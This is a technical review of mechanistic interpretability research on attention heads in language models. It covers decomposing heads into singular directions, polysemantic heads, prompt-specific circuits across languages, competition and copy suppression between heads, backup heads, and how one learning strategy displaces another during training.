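Neuron circuits are better targets for editing, but a large specificity gap doesn't make an edit safe. In Gemma-2-2B, addition, CopyColors and the two ARC tasks still lost an average of 26% to 31% of their accuracy when another task's neuron circuit was ablated. The losses on other tasks therefore need checking as well as the gap. Neuron circuits also have low consistency, so an edit to the consensus neurons may leave the behaviour intact on many prompts, as it did for IOI.

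These results apply most directly to edits that alter weights or disable components. Li and Subramani caution that the results are less informative about methods that change one direction in a model's activations, because such methods leave most of a component's output unchanged.

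## Separating the signals that pass through a shared head

Two tasks can depend on the same attention head without sharing a computation. A head reads from many directions in the residual stream and writes to many others, so each task may use directions that the other doesn't. Counting shared heads can't reveal this. Ablating a whole head can't either, because it removes the head's output in every direction at once.

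### How one head can carry separate computations

Before the softmax, and leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d_k}$, a head's attention from position $i$ to position $j$ depends on the two residual streams and a single matrix:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top \Omega\, x_j, \qquad \Omega = W_Q^\top W_K$$

Singular value decomposition splits $\Omega$ into simple pieces. Each has a query-side direction $u_k$, a key-side direction $v_k$ and a strength $\sigma_k$:

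$$s_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\,(x_i^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_j)$$

A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 pieces. A piece contributes only if $x_i$ has a component along $u_k$ and $x_j$ has one along $v_k$.

Suppose a head has two pieces, with strengths 3 and 2. On task A, the residual streams have components of 1 and 2 along the first pair of directions and none along the second, so the score is $3 \times 1 \times 2 = 6$. On task B, they have components of 1.5 and 2 along the second pair only, so the score is $2 \times 1.5 \times 2 = 6$. Ablating the head would damage both tasks, but deleting the first piece would damage only task A. The head's output can be separated in the same way, because $W_O W_V$ also has up to 64 independent directions. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits heads and MLP blocks into singular directions and reports independent computations inside single components on tasks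 including IOI.

A head may perform more functions than it has dimensions, because a network can represent extra features by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition, and it causes some interference between features. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) applies the idea to attention. If a head recognises each concept by a combination of a few singular directions, it can recognise more concepts than it has directions, and a single direction may belong to several concepts.

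### How common are heads with several functions?

Researchers call a head polysemantic if it has several unrelated functions. By 2023 they had found that one head in a four-layer model acted as a previous-token head in some parts of a prompt and as an induction head in others. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) then estimated how common such heads are in GPT-2 small.

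For each layer, researchers in one study trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of all the heads, so every feature had a separate part for each head. They defined a head's share of a feature as the length of its part divided by the total length of all the parts. For each of the 144 heads, they inspected the ten features in which it had the largest share. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of heads do at least two things. They checked one case, head 10.2, without the autoencoders. Ablating it damaged both digit copying and web address completion more than ablating any other head in layer 10.

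The estimate could be wrong in either direction, because someone inspecting ten features may miss the pattern that connects them, and a head with ten related features may also have an unrelated one that wasn't inspected. The paper's abstract gives the figure as "at least 90%", which is stronger than this evidence supports.

Two heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 show how hard it is to count a head's functions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines one that earlier work had described as measuring the width of a line of text. This head also connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours. The second head selects answers to multiple-choice questions, but it is also active in sentiment classification and dialogue. Different features are active in each case, but the head's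 key matrix maps several of them close together, and the head always copies information from the token it attends to. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head has one general function, although a short list of its features could easily make it look polysemantic.

They also point out that a head can be polysemantic without superposition, because it can write the output of each function in its own direction. An MLP neuron writes along only one direction, so later components can't tell its different meanings apart without information from other neurons.

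A single function may also be spread over several heads, which researchers call attention superposition. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained replacements for the attention layers of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. In each Pythia layer, about 6,000 simple units replace the 12 heads. Each unit writes along one direction, and only 64 are active at any token. About 25% of the learned units drew on several original heads. For example, one that predicts "you" by induction was split almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7.

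Luger and colleagues nevertheless say they know of no confirmed case of attention superposition in a real language model. They want an example of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when several heads are combined. Heads 5.0 and 5.7 wouldn't qualify, because both are recognisable induction heads. Luger and colleagues also object that units restricted to one output direction can split a single function into many pieces.

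Heads with the same role can also transmit different information. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examines several heads in one layer that attend to the previous token. The subspaces they read from overlap about as much as random subspaces would, or slightly less, so together the heads can pass on more information about that token than any one of them could. One of these heads gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token.

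### Tracing signals with ACC++

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduced ACC++, a method for finding what makes a head attend where it does. It searches for signals, the low-dimensional parts of earlier components' outputs that a later head responds to. For one head attending from one token to another, it works as follows.

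1. Decompose the head's query-key matrix $\Omega$ into singular directions. ACC++ first moves bias terms and rotary position encodings into the token vectors, so that one matrix is enough for all positions.
2. Write the residual stream at the attending position as a sum of upstream outputs, which come from the token embedding, earlier heads and earlier MLP blocks. Project each output $o_m$ onto each direction $u_k$. Every pairing gives one candidate signal, $u_k u_k^\top o_m$. Repeat this on the key side with the directions $v_k$.
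3. Score each candidate by its effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients, the averaging method in EAP-IG.
4. Remove the candidate with the highest score and recalculate the attention weight. Continue until the weight falls below a threshold $\tau$. The removed candidates are the signals that enter the circuit.

The search begins with the components that directly affect the answer's logit, then repeats for each head that supplied a signal. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has about 7,500 candidates at the attending position alone.

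Step 3 uses the attention weight after the softmax instead of the raw score, because a signal that raises every token's score equally doesn't change the attention weights. Suppose a head attends to "Mary" and "John". Signal X adds 3 to the scores of both names, signal Y adds 2 to Mary's and signal Z adds 1 to Mary's. The scores are then 6 for Mary and 3 for John, so Mary gets 95% of the attention. X contributes the most to Mary's score, but removing it leaves her attention at 95%. Removing Y lowers it to 73%, and removing Z as well lowers it to 50%. With a threshold of 60%, the circuit contains Y and Z but not X.

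ACC++ needs only one forward pass and no corrupted prompts, so differences between circuits can't come from the choice of corrupted prompt. However, it explains the model's attention and not directly its answer, so Franco and colleagues also ablated subsets of the signals on IOI. This often changed performance measurably, although it barely changed the residual stream. The threshold still depends on a heuristic. The traces also stop at MLP blocks, so they can show that a block wrote a signal but not what caused it to, which is a serious limitation when two tasks share most of their MLP blocks.

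The table gives the average circuit size for one prompt, with the size from the earlier version of the method, ACC, in brackets.

| Task | Model | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 85 (205) | 154 (639) |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 76 (123) | 147 (354) |
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 87 (688) | 215 (7,086) |
| Gender pronouns | GPT-2 small | 27 (114) | 28 (263) |
| Gender pronouns | Pythia-160M | 33 (63) | 52 (132) |
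| Gender pronouns | Gemma-2 2B | 8 (121) | 7 (806) |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 45 (176) | 81 (594) |
| Greater-than | Pythia-160M | 43 (78) | 88 (177) |

These node counts are not comparable with the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit. ACC's average of 205 nodes is more than the total number of heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, so the method presumably counts a component again when it acts on a different pair of tokens.

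Most of the signals use only one singular direction, which makes them easier to describe. For each signal from 100 IOI prompts, a language model read passages that strongly activated the signal and proposed a short description. A judge model then used the description to try to tell such passages from random ones. Franco and colleagues called a signal interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for the strongly activating passages than for the random ones. By this standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is fairly lenient because a vague description can pass if it does better than chance. In Gemma-2 2B, the judge's median accuracy was 60%.

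### One task, several prompt-specific circuits

IOI prompts come in two name orders. The answer is the first name in ABBA prompts ("Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to") and the second name in BABA prompts ("Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to"). Franco and colleagues traced prompts in both orders, with 15 wordings of each, and kept only those the model answered correctly. They described each circuit as a set of edges with their singular directions, measured the Jaccard distance between every pair of circuits, and clustered the circuits.

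GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group, with no clear subdivision by wording. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller groups based on the prompts' wording. Averaging over all the prompts would have hidden both patterns, and the appropriate way to divide the prompts differs between the two models.

Name-mover head 9.9 has the same role in both of GPT-2 small's groups, but the signals that direct its attention differ. In the BABA prompt, four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Inhibition head 8.6 writes the same feature at "to", and head 9.9 matches the two. In the ABBA prompt, the correct name comes first, so this feature can't identify it. Head 9.9 relies on more general cues about repeated or parallel structure.

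To compare the two groups, Franco and colleagues took a typical circuit from each and added up the signals arriving at each head. Many heads received similar signals in both, but the signals that reached head 9.9 at the final token had a negative cosine similarity. This doesn't prove that there are two mechanisms, because a single mechanism would also produce opposite signals if one direction encoded the correct name's place in the pair, with positive values for second and negative for first. The clustering is better evidence of a difference because it depends on which directions a circuit uses, not on their signs.

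Wang and colleagues showed that the inhibition heads transmit the repeated name's position, but not how the model represents it. Features from the induction layers suggested that the model encodes whether the repeated name came before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues tested this by replacing the outputs of those layers at the second mention of the repeated name with outputs from another prompt. When the other prompt had different names and extra filler text but kept the same order around "and", 93% of the logit difference remained. When it differed only in having "alongside" instead of "and", 43% remained. Claims that the IOI circuit tracks the position of names therefore need testing on sentences that connect the names in other ways.

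### Languages as a test of sharing

Translation changes nearly every word of a prompt but can keep the task the same, so it is a demanding test of whether a shared head carries shared signals. *The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared IOI in English and Chinese. It measured how often each head in the multilingual model BLOOM-560M made a large contribution to the residual stream across 50 prompts in each language. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between English and Chinese IOI, and 0.48 between English IOI and an unrelated English task about verb tense. Some of the agreement between languages therefore probably comes from heads that are active on many tasks. Path patching and tests of individual heads gave stronger evidence by showing that most of the important heads performed the same IOI function in both languages.

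Zhang and colleagues then compared two models with the same architecture but separate training data, GPT-2 small for English and a version of CPM for Chinese. Both had duplicate-token, induction, inhibition and name-mover heads. GPT-2 small also had negative name movers, while CPM had a copy-suppression head that takes information directly from the duplicate-token heads and lowers the repeated name's logit. CPM ranked the correct name above all other tokens on only 57.5% of prompts, compared with 97.5% for GPT-2 small. The result supports the idea that the models share a set of head roles, but it can't show that they share directions, because their residual streams have no common coordinates.

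Languages can also need different operations; for example, English usually marks the past tense on the verb, but Chinese does not. In Qwen2-0.5B, Zhang and colleagues found a copying head, 21.3, that was active about equally often in both languages, and a past-tense head, 19.4, that was often active only in English. The model also used its MLP blocks to add the English past-tense ending.

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, asked when this kind of sharing occurs. They studied subject-verb agreement in 29 languages, using models from five families. Each prompt gave a verb's infinitive and a pronoun, and the model had to produce the matching present-tense form. The researchers patched one head's output from a prompt with the right pronoun into a prompt with another, and calculated

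$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the logit of the correct ending minus the logit of the other pronoun's ending. This gave a map of important heads for each language. In languages that change the verb to match the subject, the maps were clearly similar. A broader measure, the rise in the correct token's logit, could also include languages without agreement, and their maps resembled the others much less. English marks agreement only in the third person singular, and its maps became more similar to those of the agreeing languages in exactly those cases. Sharing therefore seems to depend more on the operation that the prompt requires than on the language itself. The comparison used the absolute size of each effect, however, so a head that helps in one language and hinders in another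 would count as a match.

For each pair of languages, they then took the heads that ranked among the 20 most important in both and measured how each head's attention divided between the pronoun, the infinitive and the rest of the prompt. These profiles had an average similarity of about 0.93 across languages with agreement. This is weaker evidence of sharing than the English result, because most of the attention went to the rest of the prompt, which makes almost any two profiles look alike. If the measure is cosine similarity, even the average profiles for languages with and without agreement, which Gidi and colleagues present as clearly different, would score 0.98.

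Franco and colleagues compared the signals themselves by tracing IOI in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model. They confirmed that the languages reuse components. When they clustered the circuits by edges and singular directions, the main division was again between the two name orders, and each side included all four languages. Within each side, the circuits grouped by language, although Spanish and Portuguese mixed more than the rest. This suggests that some signals are common to all four languages and others are specific to one.

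The distance between two languages' circuits also rose with the languages' syntactic distance (a correlation of 0.83) and their distance in the language family tree (0.88). These figures come from only six pairs of languages, and three of the four languages are Romance, so the difference between English and the rest could account for much of the correlation. The clustering also doesn't show that the language-specific signals do different things, because circuits can differ in structure and still be interchangeable, as with phantom specialization. Testing this would require inserting a Spanish signal into an English prompt and checking whether the name mover still finds the right name.

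Other cross-language studies examine whole heads without separating the signals inside them. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) identifies heads in EuroLLM, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 that serve several grammatical relations and translation directions, and suggests that their outputs share some component across these uses. They may, but a head could also use a separate part of its output for each relation or translation direction. Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, disabled 384 heads of Aya-23 8B one at a time and found some that affected only English answers and others that affected only Hindi. With so many heads and 500 questions per language, some heads would look language-specific by chance.

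### Is a head the right unit?

The head may be the wrong unit to compare if heads can have several functions and share functions with other heads. This is hard to test in real language models because no one knows in advance what computations they contain. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) instead uses small transformers trained on artificial sequences. Several independent hidden factors generate each sequence, and the correct way to update a prediction about each factor is known mathematically. The trained models represent the factors separately, in orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream.

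Attention heads need not each handle a single factor. The correct update for a factor fixes only the heads' total contribution to that factor's subspace. Suppose the update requires 0.6 of the information about the factor at some earlier token. One head could attend to that token with a weight of 0.6 and pass on everything about the factor. Two heads with weights of 0.9 and 0.3 that each pass on half would give the same total, $0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6$, and could also contribute to other factors. Some heads specialised in one factor, some combined to handle one, and some worked on several, depending on the number of heads, the data-generating process and the course of training.

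Individual attention patterns can look meaningless even when the heads together perform an exact calculation. The paper proposes measuring "effective subspace attention", which combines the heads' attention weights with what each head writes into a given subspace. Researchers can calculate it only for a subspace they have already identified, and finding one is much harder in a pretrained model.

Given this result, a shared head doesn't imply that two computations depend on each other, nor do separate representations imply separate heads. Heads are still useful for finding where to look when comparing tasks, and ablation results still hold for the head as a whole. Splitting a head into single directions isn't always better, because a computation that needs many directions at once would look like many computations. Luger and colleagues suspect that some attention functions are like this, perhaps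 including the answer-selection head's.

### Which claims need evidence about signals

Ablating or patching whole heads is enough to show that two tasks depend on the same head. To show that the head has the same role in both, researchers also need to compare where it attends and how its output affects the answer, as Zhang and colleagues did. Neither result shows that the head carries the same information in both tasks.

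Claiming that two tasks share a computation inside a head requires evidence about signals. So does assuming that changing one direction for task A will have the same effect on task B, or no effect. The most direct test is to save one signal from a run on task A, insert it along the same directions during a run on task B, and check whether the receiving head's attention shifts as predicted. An equally large change along other directions that the head reads from would serve as a control. Merullo and colleagues' repair of Colored Objects partly tested this, but it changed the inhibition heads' whole output and so didn't identify the directions involved.

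Showing that a shared head does different things on two tasks also requires exchanging the signals between the tasks, because different signals can have the same effect. Neuron-level and feature-level circuits can narrow down where two tasks diverge, but they don't show which part of a head's input determines its attention.

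## Measuring competition between behaviours within attention heads

Two behaviours that share a head can use separate signals without interfering with each other, but they can also conflict. Researchers use "competition" for three situations. On a single prompt, some heads may push towards one answer while others push towards a rival answer. Two behaviours may also require the same head to do different things, such as attend to different tokens. During training, one mechanism may displace another.

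To measure competition between rival answers, researchers calculate how much each head adds to the logit of one answer relative to the other. To look for conflicting demands on a head, they ablate two sets of components separately and together. They can detect displacement only by comparing checkpoints from one training run. These separate measurements are needed because evidence for one kind of competition is not evidence for the others. For example, a head that pushes against the right answer may be doing the same thing it does on every other prompt.

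### Direct contributions to rival answers

The residual stream is a sum, so researchers can divide the logit difference between two answers into one part for each component. Let $h$ be a head's output at the final position, and let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be the vectors that the model uses to calculate the logits of answers $a$ and $b$. The head's direct contribution is

$$c_h = (w_a - w_b)^\top h$$

A positive value favours $a$. The model rescales the residual stream before calculating the logits, so the parts add up exactly only if every component's output gets the same rescaling.

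Suppose one head raises the logit of "Google" by 1.5 and that of "Apple" by 0.3. It contributes 1.2 to the logit difference in favour of "Google". Another head lowers the logit of "Google" by 1.1 and that of "Apple" by 0.2, so it contributes −0.9. The second head favours "Apple" even though it lowers both logits. The measure leaves out a head's effects through later components.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used direct contributions to study conflicts between a fact a model has memorised and a false statement in the prompt. For example, given "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the model could recall "Apple" or copy "Google". GPT-2 small gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one on 96% of 10,000 such prompts.

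Several heads in layers 9 and 10 strongly favoured the false answer. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 (L10H7 and L11H10 in the paper's notation) favoured the true one, supplying 33% and 37% of the total contribution in that direction. These percentages exclude the heads that favoured the false answer, so they don't mean the two heads controlled 70% of the outcome. Ablating both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

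Both heads attend mainly to the false answer in the prompt and lower its logit, but do little to raise the logit of the true answer. This explains why multiplying their attention to the false answer by 5 made GPT-2 small favour the true answer on about half of the prompts. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share of true answers from 30% to about 50%.

### Do these heads suppress falsehoods or copying?

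The results so far have two possible explanations. The heads might suppress only answers that conflict with what the model has memorised, or they might suppress anything the model is about to copy from the prompt, whether true or false. Both explanations predict the same behaviour when the copied answer is false.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are also the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, which performs a task that doesn't depend on facts about the world. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a three-step mechanism.

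1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes other continuations, including "war", more likely.

To measure how much of the head's effect this explains, the researchers removed everything else it does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered those tokens' own logits. Let $D_{\text{kept}}$ be the average KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions with only this part of the head, and $D_{\text{ablated}}$ the divergence after mean ablation of the head's direct effect. The share explained is

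$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}} = 76.9\%$$

This mechanism does not depend on whether the copied token is true. Ortu and colleagues describe their results as consistent with it, but they also present the two heads as part of the mechanism for recalling facts.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the two explanations by replacing the false answer in each prompt with the true one. The iPhone prompt then states that Apple developed the iPhone, and the model has to complete the same sentence. Strengthening the heads should make the model less likely to answer "Apple" if they suppress copying in general, but not if they only suppress falsehoods.

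The share of true answers fell steadily as the researchers increased the heads' attention to the stated answer. In GPT-2 small, it was below 90% when they multiplied the attention by 5 and below 70% when they multiplied it by 10. In Pythia-6.9B, it was also below 70% at a multiplier of 10, and most of the other answers were "the" or "also". Large multipliers can disrupt a model in other ways, so the effect has to be compared with that of strengthening other heads. Strengthening random heads from the same layers of GPT-2 small had little effect up to a multiplier of 10, but that control used the original prompts with false answers. The prompts with true answers would have been a closer match. Together with the mechanism that McDougall and colleagues found, the results still favour general copy suppression.

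Many of the apparent successes in recalling facts may also involve copying. In 62% of the GPT-2 small prompts, the subject contained the true answer, as in a question about who makes the "Nintendo DS Lite". Campregher and colleagues separated these prompts from the rest and multiplied the two heads' attention to the false answer by 10. The model then gave the true answer on 71% of the prompts whose subject contained it, but on only 23% of the rest. On 45% of the rest, it gave neither the true nor the false answer, so suppressing the false answer doesn't ensure that the model recalls the fact. The gap between the two groups was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, which suggests that it relied more on memorised facts.

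*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) found another problem with the prompts. Ortu and colleagues meant to include only facts that each model could complete correctly without the false statement. Only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 small prompts met this condition, compared with 9,137 of the Pythia-6.9B prompts. So on many prompts, the false statement was not competing with the model's preferred answer. The main findings about the heads still held after Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts properly.

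The size of the competition also depends on the form of the prompt. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", the share of true answers in GPT-2 small rose from 5% to just under 50%. Strengthening the two heads on the original prompts had about the same effect. Repeating the sentence seems to strengthen copying, so the original 96% figure is not a general measure of how strongly the prompt outweighs memory in GPT-2 small.

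Average contributions can also hide strong effects in opposite directions. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found that head 24.5 favoured the false answer when the answers were locations, but the true answer when they were languages. Its average contribution was 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so a researcher who ranked heads by their averages would probably ignore it. In Llama-3.1-8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that strongly favoured the false answer. Disabling it, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to about 22%. They could not tell whether the mechanism was more spread out in this model or whether measuring direct contributions had missed the important heads.

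### Testing for conflicting demands on one head

Opposing contributions come from different heads, or from one head on different prompts. They don't show that two behaviours need one head to do incompatible things at the same time. To look for this, researchers can choose a set of components for each behaviour and test whether the two sets' effects simply add up. If $L(A)$ is the loss in a score when they ablate set $A$, the interaction is

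$$I(A,B) = L(A \cup B) - L(A) - L(B)$$

Suppose a prompt calls for two behaviours, and a shared head divides its attention equally between the tokens needed for each. Set $A$ directs the head to the first behaviour's token, and set $B$ to the second's. The score for the first behaviour is 2 when its token gets all of the head's attention, 1 when it gets half and 0 when it gets none, so the intact model scores 1. Ablating $A$ lowers the score to 0, a loss of 1. Ablating $B$ frees the head's attention for the first behaviour's token and raises the score to 2, a loss of −1. Ablating both lowers the score to 0, a loss of 1. The interaction is $1 - (1 - 1) = 1$.

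Unfortunately, two other relations between components can give exactly the same interaction. The table compares them using invented numbers.

| Relation between the sets | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B add to the answer independently | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| A and B direct one head to different tokens | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
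| B suppresses what A copies | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B is a backup for A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

In the third case, $A$ raises the right answer's advantage by 3 and $B$ lowers it by 1. Without $A$, $B$ has nothing to suppress, so removing $A$ lowers the advantage by only 2. In the fourth case, $B$ does little in the intact model but takes over when $A$ is missing. The interaction then describes what the model can do after an ablation, rather than conflict or even much cooperation between $A$ and $B$ in the intact model.

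The sets of heads should not overlap. A joint ablation removes a shared head once, but the sum of the separate losses counts its effect twice, which pushes the interaction below zero. Scores near chance cause a similar problem, because the second ablation has little performance left to remove.

The IOI circuit contains both backup and suppression effects. Wang and colleagues found that ablating GPT-2 small's three name movers alone does little damage. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating them together with the eight backup name movers did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. Reduced suppression also contributes to this resilience. McDougall and colleagues compared every later head's contribution before and after removing the name movers, and found that heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the total compensation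 because they stopped suppressing the name once it was no longer being copied.

Compensation of this kind also occurs outside IOI. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it on general text and found that later components partly made up for the loss of many heads, in models of different sizes and families. A positive interaction between two sets of heads is therefore unsurprising and is weak evidence of conflicting demands.

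Gong and colleagues turned the interaction into a method for finding backups. They measure the effect of ablating each head $u$, first in the intact model and then after removing a chosen set $S$. The head's score is the increase in the size of that effect:

$$\text{score}(u) = E(u \mid S) - E(u)$$

Here $E$ measures the size of the change in the logits, giving more weight to changes that affect likely tokens. If the effects were single numbers instead of changes to all the logits, this would equal $I(S, \{u\})$.

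With the three name movers as $S$, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67%, because a dormant backup can look like an irrelevant head until something activates it. When the researchers instead removed each of 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers for damage and depth, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to damage in general.

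In another test, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the heads they had identified at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell sharply, which shows that changes in those heads had been making up for the loss. Holding outputs fixed could also help separate backups from conflicting demands. If an interaction arises because $B$ changes its output when $A$ is missing, holding $B$'s output fixed while ablating $A$ should remove the interaction. If the conflict is inside a shared head that both sets feed, fixing $B$'s output should make little difference. Researchers would then need to check whether the shared head's attention moves from one behaviour's token to the other's.

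### Do behaviours compete for limited head capacity?

Behaviours might also conflict because a head has limited capacity. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) asks how many relations between tokens the query and key matrices of one attention layer can encode. The layer's budget is its total key dimension, which is the number of heads multiplied by $d_k$, the length of each head's key vectors.

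The simplest version has $m$ items, each of which must attend to one particular other item whenever both are in the prompt. The items' embeddings have $d$ dimensions. When $m$ is much larger than $d$, the embeddings have to overlap (the superposition described earlier), so each relation adds noise to the others stored in the same head. In Adler's construction, a head that handles $B$ items needs

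$$d_k \gtrsim \frac{B^2}{d^2}\log m$$

to keep the right target above the noise. A single head has to handle all $m$ items, so it needs a key dimension that grows with $(m/d)^2\log m$. If $m/d$ heads each handle $d$ items, each needs only about $\log m$, for a total that grows with $(m/d)\log m$. With 512 items and 64 dimensions, $m/d$ is 8, and one large head would need about eight times the total key dimension of eight small ones, leaving aside constant factors. This gives a reason to have many heads even when each item attends to only one other. A different design for the single head might do better, as Adler acknowledges.

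In single-layer experiments, performance rose abruptly once the key dimension reached a threshold, which closely followed $m \log m / d$ ($R^2 = 0.94$). Several small heads often succeeded when one large head with the same total key dimension failed. Using several small heads remained better in a full transformer layer with GPT-2's token embeddings, although the task was still artificial retrieval.

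There appears to be very little direct evidence that behaviours in trained language models compete for head capacity. Adler argues that the theory is consistent with others' observations of such models, including their use of many small heads, but doesn't measure how close any model is to its limit. Adler also cites the observation that researchers can often remove many heads with little effect on performance, and takes it as a sign that the models have more capacity than they heavily use. This counts against strong competition. The inhibition heads that attend to the wrong colours in Colored Objects don't show a shortage of capacity either, since nothing suggests that IOI is using them at the same time.

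Researchers could test for competition directly by training models that differ only in their total key dimension, adding a second behaviour to the training data, and checking whether the first behaviour gets worse. If the behaviours compete for capacity, the first should worsen less in models with a larger key dimension.

### Mechanisms that help and then displace each other in training

Competition is easier to observe in small models whose whole training run is available. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with two layers, eight attention heads per layer and no MLP blocks. Each training sequence contained two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a third image for the model to label. One of the first two images always belonged to the same class as the third.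 Each of the 12,800 classes kept the same label throughout training.

A model can solve this task by finding the matching image in the prompt and copying its label, which is in-context learning, or by memorising each class's label during training. The models eventually learned a variant of the second strategy, in which they used the memorised label only if it appeared somewhere in the prompt. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL).

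To see which strategy dominated, the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt. If class X had label 24 in training and class Y had label 25, the prompt would pair X with 25 and Y with 24. When asked about X, a model using in-context learning answers 25, while one using CIWL answers 24. In-context learning dominated early in training. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, after which CIWL took over.

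Both strategies used the same second-layer heads to copy a label to the output, but the first-layer heads changed which token they attended to. During in-context learning, they attended to the previous token and so connected each image to its label, as in an ordinary induction circuit. Later, they attended to the current token instead, and the second layer selected the label that the model had memorised for the third image.

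Singh and colleagues tested this by combining weights from different checkpoints. When they replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with its final trained version, the models still went from in-context learning to CIWL at the usual times. When they instead kept the first layer from one checkpoint, the model behaved almost as it had at that checkpoint. The transition therefore came from changes in the first layer.

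The shared second layer also let CIWL help in-context learning to form. On data solvable only by in-context learning, models trained from scratch made very slow progress, but they learned quickly when given a finished second layer from an ordinary run. That layer might have helped only because the ordinary run had gone through in-context learning, so the researchers repeated the test with second layers from models trained on data that allowed only CIWL. Layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training still enabled in-context learning, but earlier and later ones did not. Once CIWL had fully formed, switching to data that allowed both strategies did not produce in-context learning. The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

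They summarise the process in a simple mathematical model, which learns four vectors by minimising

$$\big(\lVert a^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - a \otimes b \otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\big)\,\lVert d^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - d \otimes b \otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert a \otimes d\rVert^2$$

Starred vectors are the targets, and $\otimes$ is a product that is correct only if all its parts are. In-context learning and CIWL both need $b$ and $c$, which represent the second layer, so progress on either strategy helps the other. In-context learning also needs $a$, and CIWL needs $d$. These two vectors represent the two uses of the first layer, and the last term penalises having both. The vector $d$ is longer than $a$ and takes more time to learn, so in-context learning forms first. The constant $\mu$ gives CIWL a lower final loss, so CIWL eventually dominates.

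If $\mu$ were zero, CIWL would have no advantage, and in-context learning should persist because it forms faster. Singh and colleagues reasoned that in-context learning was at a disadvantage because it had to match two different images of the same character. When they made the matching images identical, in-context learning did persist. The same change preserved it in 12-layer transformers with MLP blocks, where it had only partly faded without the change. For those models, they compared behaviour and did not trace circuits.

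The two-layer experiments are strong evidence about competition because the researchers could retrain the models and swap their layers. But they designed the task so that both strategies would work on every training sequence, and the models learned only one kind of problem. A language model learns many behaviours at once and has far more heads, so different heads could handle the two uses of the first layer. The small models had eight heads in that layer and could in principle have divided them this way too, but the experiments don't show how many heads a model would need for the two strategies to coexist permanently.

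## Matching attention heads between models

The label "layer 5, head 3" identifies a set of weights in one trained model. The head with the same label in another model may do something entirely different, because the order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary. All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream $x$ and add their outputs to it:

$$x' = x + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{head}_h(x)$$

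An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order doesn't matter. If a researcher swaps all the weights of heads 3 and 7 in a layer, the model produces exactly the same outputs, but each head now has the other's number. The 12 heads in each layer of GPT-2 small can be ordered in about 479 million ways, and nothing in training makes two models with different seeds end up with the same order.

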